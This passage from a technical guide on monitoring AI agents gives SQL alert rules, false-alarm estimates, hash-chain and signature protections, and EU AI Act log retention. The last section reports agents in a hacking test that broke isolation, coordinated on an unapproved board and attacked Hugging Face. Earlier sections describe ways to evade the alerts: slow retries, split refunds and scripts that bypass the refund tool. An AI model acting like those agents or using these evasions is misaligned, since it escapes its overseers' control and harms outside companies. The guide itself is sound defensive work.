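At 200 megabytes a day, sampling product searches probably saves too little to be worthwhile. A larger company that does sample them should still count every search by each agent, so that it can notice when an agent that normally does 20 searches an hour suddenly does 5,000.

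### Three detection rules

These rules use SQL, a common query language, and assume that the SIEM has already removed duplicate records. They use short field names instead of OCSF's full paths. The burst rule looks for an agent that gets at least five refusals in five minutes:

```sql
SELECT agent, session, COUNT(*) AS refusals
FROM decisions
WHERE decision = 'deny'
  AND mode = 'enforce'
  AND time > NOW() - INTERVAL '5 minutes'
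GROUP BY agent, session
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 5;
```

An agent under an attacker's influence may try several amounts or tools until one works, and each failed attempt leaves a record. AgentCap lowers the agent's trust score in response to these failures. A patient attacker can stay below the threshold by making one attempt an hour or by starting a new session each time.

The split-refund rule starts from a refusal like B's. It looks for at least two refunds that the policy then allowed on the same order, with a total that reaches the limit:

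```sql
SELECT b.decision_id, b.order_id, SUM(a.amount) AS total
FROM decisions b
JOIN decisions a
  ON a.order_id = b.order_id
 AND a.time > b.time
 AND a.time < b.time + INTERVAL '7 days'
WHERE b.tool = 'process_refund'
  AND b.decision = 'deny'
  AND b.amount >= 500
  AND a.tool = 'process_refund'
  AND a.decision = 'allow'
GROUP BY b.decision_id, b.order_id
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 2 AND SUM(a.amount) >= 500;
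```

If the agent is refused a $620 refund and then gets two refunds of $310, the total is $620 and the rule fires. The rule works across conversations and also catches a $310 refund followed by one of $250. But it fires only after the policy has allowed the second refund, so it can't replace a running limit on each order. It also misses an agent that splits the refund from the start without first asking for $620. Dropping the condition about an earlier refusal would catch that agent, but it would also produce more alerts about ordinary customers who returned two items.

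The missing-record rule compares the shop's payments with its decisions:

```sql
SELECT p.payment_id, p.order_id, p.amount
FROM refund_payments p
LEFT JOIN decisions d
  ON d.decision_id = p.decision_id
 AND d.decision = 'allow'
 AND d.order_id = p.order_id
 AND d.amount = p.amount
WHERE p.made_by = 'agent'
  AND p.time < NOW() - INTERVAL '15 minutes'
  AND d.decision_id IS NULL;
```

The search reports payments with no decision, payments that differ from the amount the policy allowed, and refunds that went out despite a "deny" in log-only mode. The 15-minute delay gives slow records time to arrive. A separate search should look for two payments with the same decision ID, since one decision should lead to one payment.

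The list of payments has to come from the payment provider's statement. A script that uses the provider's key bypasses the refund tool, so its payments appear only in that statement. The statement may not show that an agent made the payment, but some services are starting to record this. Google's *AgentAttributionInfo*, for example, defines fields for the agent's type, ID and name and for its owner's email address, which a SIEM could match to the decision records.

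### False alarms and measured results

Many alerts will have innocent causes:

| Rule | Likely false alarm | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of refusals | A new policy refuses orders that lack a date | Group alerts by policy revision and send them to the policy's owner |
| Split refund | The first $310 payment failed and the agent tried again | Count only completed payments |
| Missing record | The decision record got lost or arrived late | Check the decision point's local disk |

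Estimates made in advance can be badly wrong, as the burst rule shows. If refusals fell randomly on 2% of calls, five refusals in a ten-call task would occur once every four or five months at 10,000 tasks a day. But agents often repeat a refused call. If an agent makes the same refused call five times in quick succession in 1% of tasks, the rule produces 100 alerts a day.

Even an accurate rule can overwhelm the people who read its alerts. Suppose agents run 10,000 tasks a day, one of which involves misuse, and a rule always detects the misuse but also flags 1% of ordinary tasks. The analyst gets about 101 alerts a day, only one of which is real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes more than eight hours.

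Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured how many abnormal results, including refusals, it takes for AgentCap to isolate an agent. The default settings required three in a row, and the number ranged from 1 to 10 across 23 configurations. The legitimate request in each trial still went through. The researchers supplied the abnormal results, so the experiment measured how fast AgentCap reacts but not how well it distinguishes an attack from a confused agent.

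The shop can check its alert rules with test orders. Once a month, someone could ask the agent for one $620 refund and two $310 refunds, and make one payment without a decision. This would show whether the alerts arrive and how long they take. To estimate how many false alarms the rules would raise, the shop could run them on a month of old records before sending any alerts to an analyst.

Missing-record alerts also help to detect lost logs. If the agents make 500 refunds a day and delivery loses 1% of the records, the rule produces about five false alarms a day, and more when delivery gets worse. OPA can also number the requests it receives, but it uses the same numbering for its other request logs, so a gap doesn't always mean that a decision record is missing.

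### Hash chains, signatures and separate storage

An employee who arranged improper refunds for a friend might also try to delete the records. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous record's hash in the next one. For record *r*ₙ, the software calculates:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. If A, B and C are the first records in a chain and someone deletes B, the hash stored with C no longer matches. But a person who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate the hashes of all later records. They can also delete the newest records without breaking the chain.

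The shop therefore has to copy the latest hash to a place that person can't change. If it does this every hour, an intruder can secretly rewrite only the records written since the last copy. Each decision point should keep its own chain, because a shared one would force all of them to write their records one at a time. The software also has to calculate the hash after masking, so that an auditor who has only the masked records can check it.

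The decision point digitally signs each record with its private key, so anyone with the public key can check where the record came from. An intruder who takes over the decision point can also sign false records. Keeping the key in separate hardware may not prevent this, because the intruder may still be able to request signatures.

| Protection | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
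| Hash chain, with the latest hash stored elsewhere | Nobody changed, removed or reordered the records up to that hash | Whether the engine recorded every decision |
| Signature | Someone with access to the decision point's key signed the record | Whether other records are missing |
| Separate storage | The shop's agent team couldn't alter the copy, if the access rules held | What happened before the copy arrived |

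Separate storage is probably the most useful of these protections for a small organization, since it needs no new cryptography. The SIEM's storage should belong to an account that the agent's developers can't administer, and should block changes until the retention period ends. The other protections matter more when the organization has to convince an outside auditor who doesn't trust its staff.

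Newer work also covers the software that produces the records. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) welcomed TRACE, a specification for hardware-attested evidence about AI agents, supported by AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others. In hardware attestation, a processor signs a description of the program it is running. This could help an auditor confirm which policy engine made a decision, but not whether the facts that engine received were true.

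### How long to keep the records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organization that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the current dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that also decides which customers can buy on credit might be.

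Six months of the shop's records would take up about 37 gigabytes. Logging only policy decisions may not satisfy Article 12, because the logs have to help people recognize risks in the AI system as a whole. For example, a credit agent might follow every access rule and still treat applicants unfairly, for reasons that might never appear in a decision record.

Under European data protection law, however, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs it. Deleting a customer's details from an old record would break a hash chain. The shop can avoid this by keeping those details in a separate store and including only a keyed hash of them in the chained record, with a different key for each customer. It can then delete the details and the key without breaking the chain.

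### Agents outside the mediated path

Decision records cover only calls that pass through an enforcement point, and an operator may not connect an intrusion to its own agents until after it has ended. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), a group of OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July.

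METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, although they should have been isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

If agents reach a network without going through a gateway, the gateway has no decisions to record. Its log may have unusually few entries, and the burst rule won't fire because the gateway hasn't refused anything. The missing-record rule doesn't help either when the target belongs to another company, since the operator has no activity log from that company to compare with the gateway's log.

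The operator needs evidence from outside the decision stream. A firewall can record every connection from the agents' computers to an address other than the gateway. The model provider's usage records can show an agent that has been working for an hour with no recorded tool calls. That agent may be writing a long report, but someone should check.

Some coordinated activity would be hard to see even if every call passed through the gateway. Split evenly among 1,200 agents, 70,000 messages come to about 58 each, which a per-agent limit might easily allow. A rule that grouped calls by destination would show 1,200 supposedly separate agents writing to the same place.
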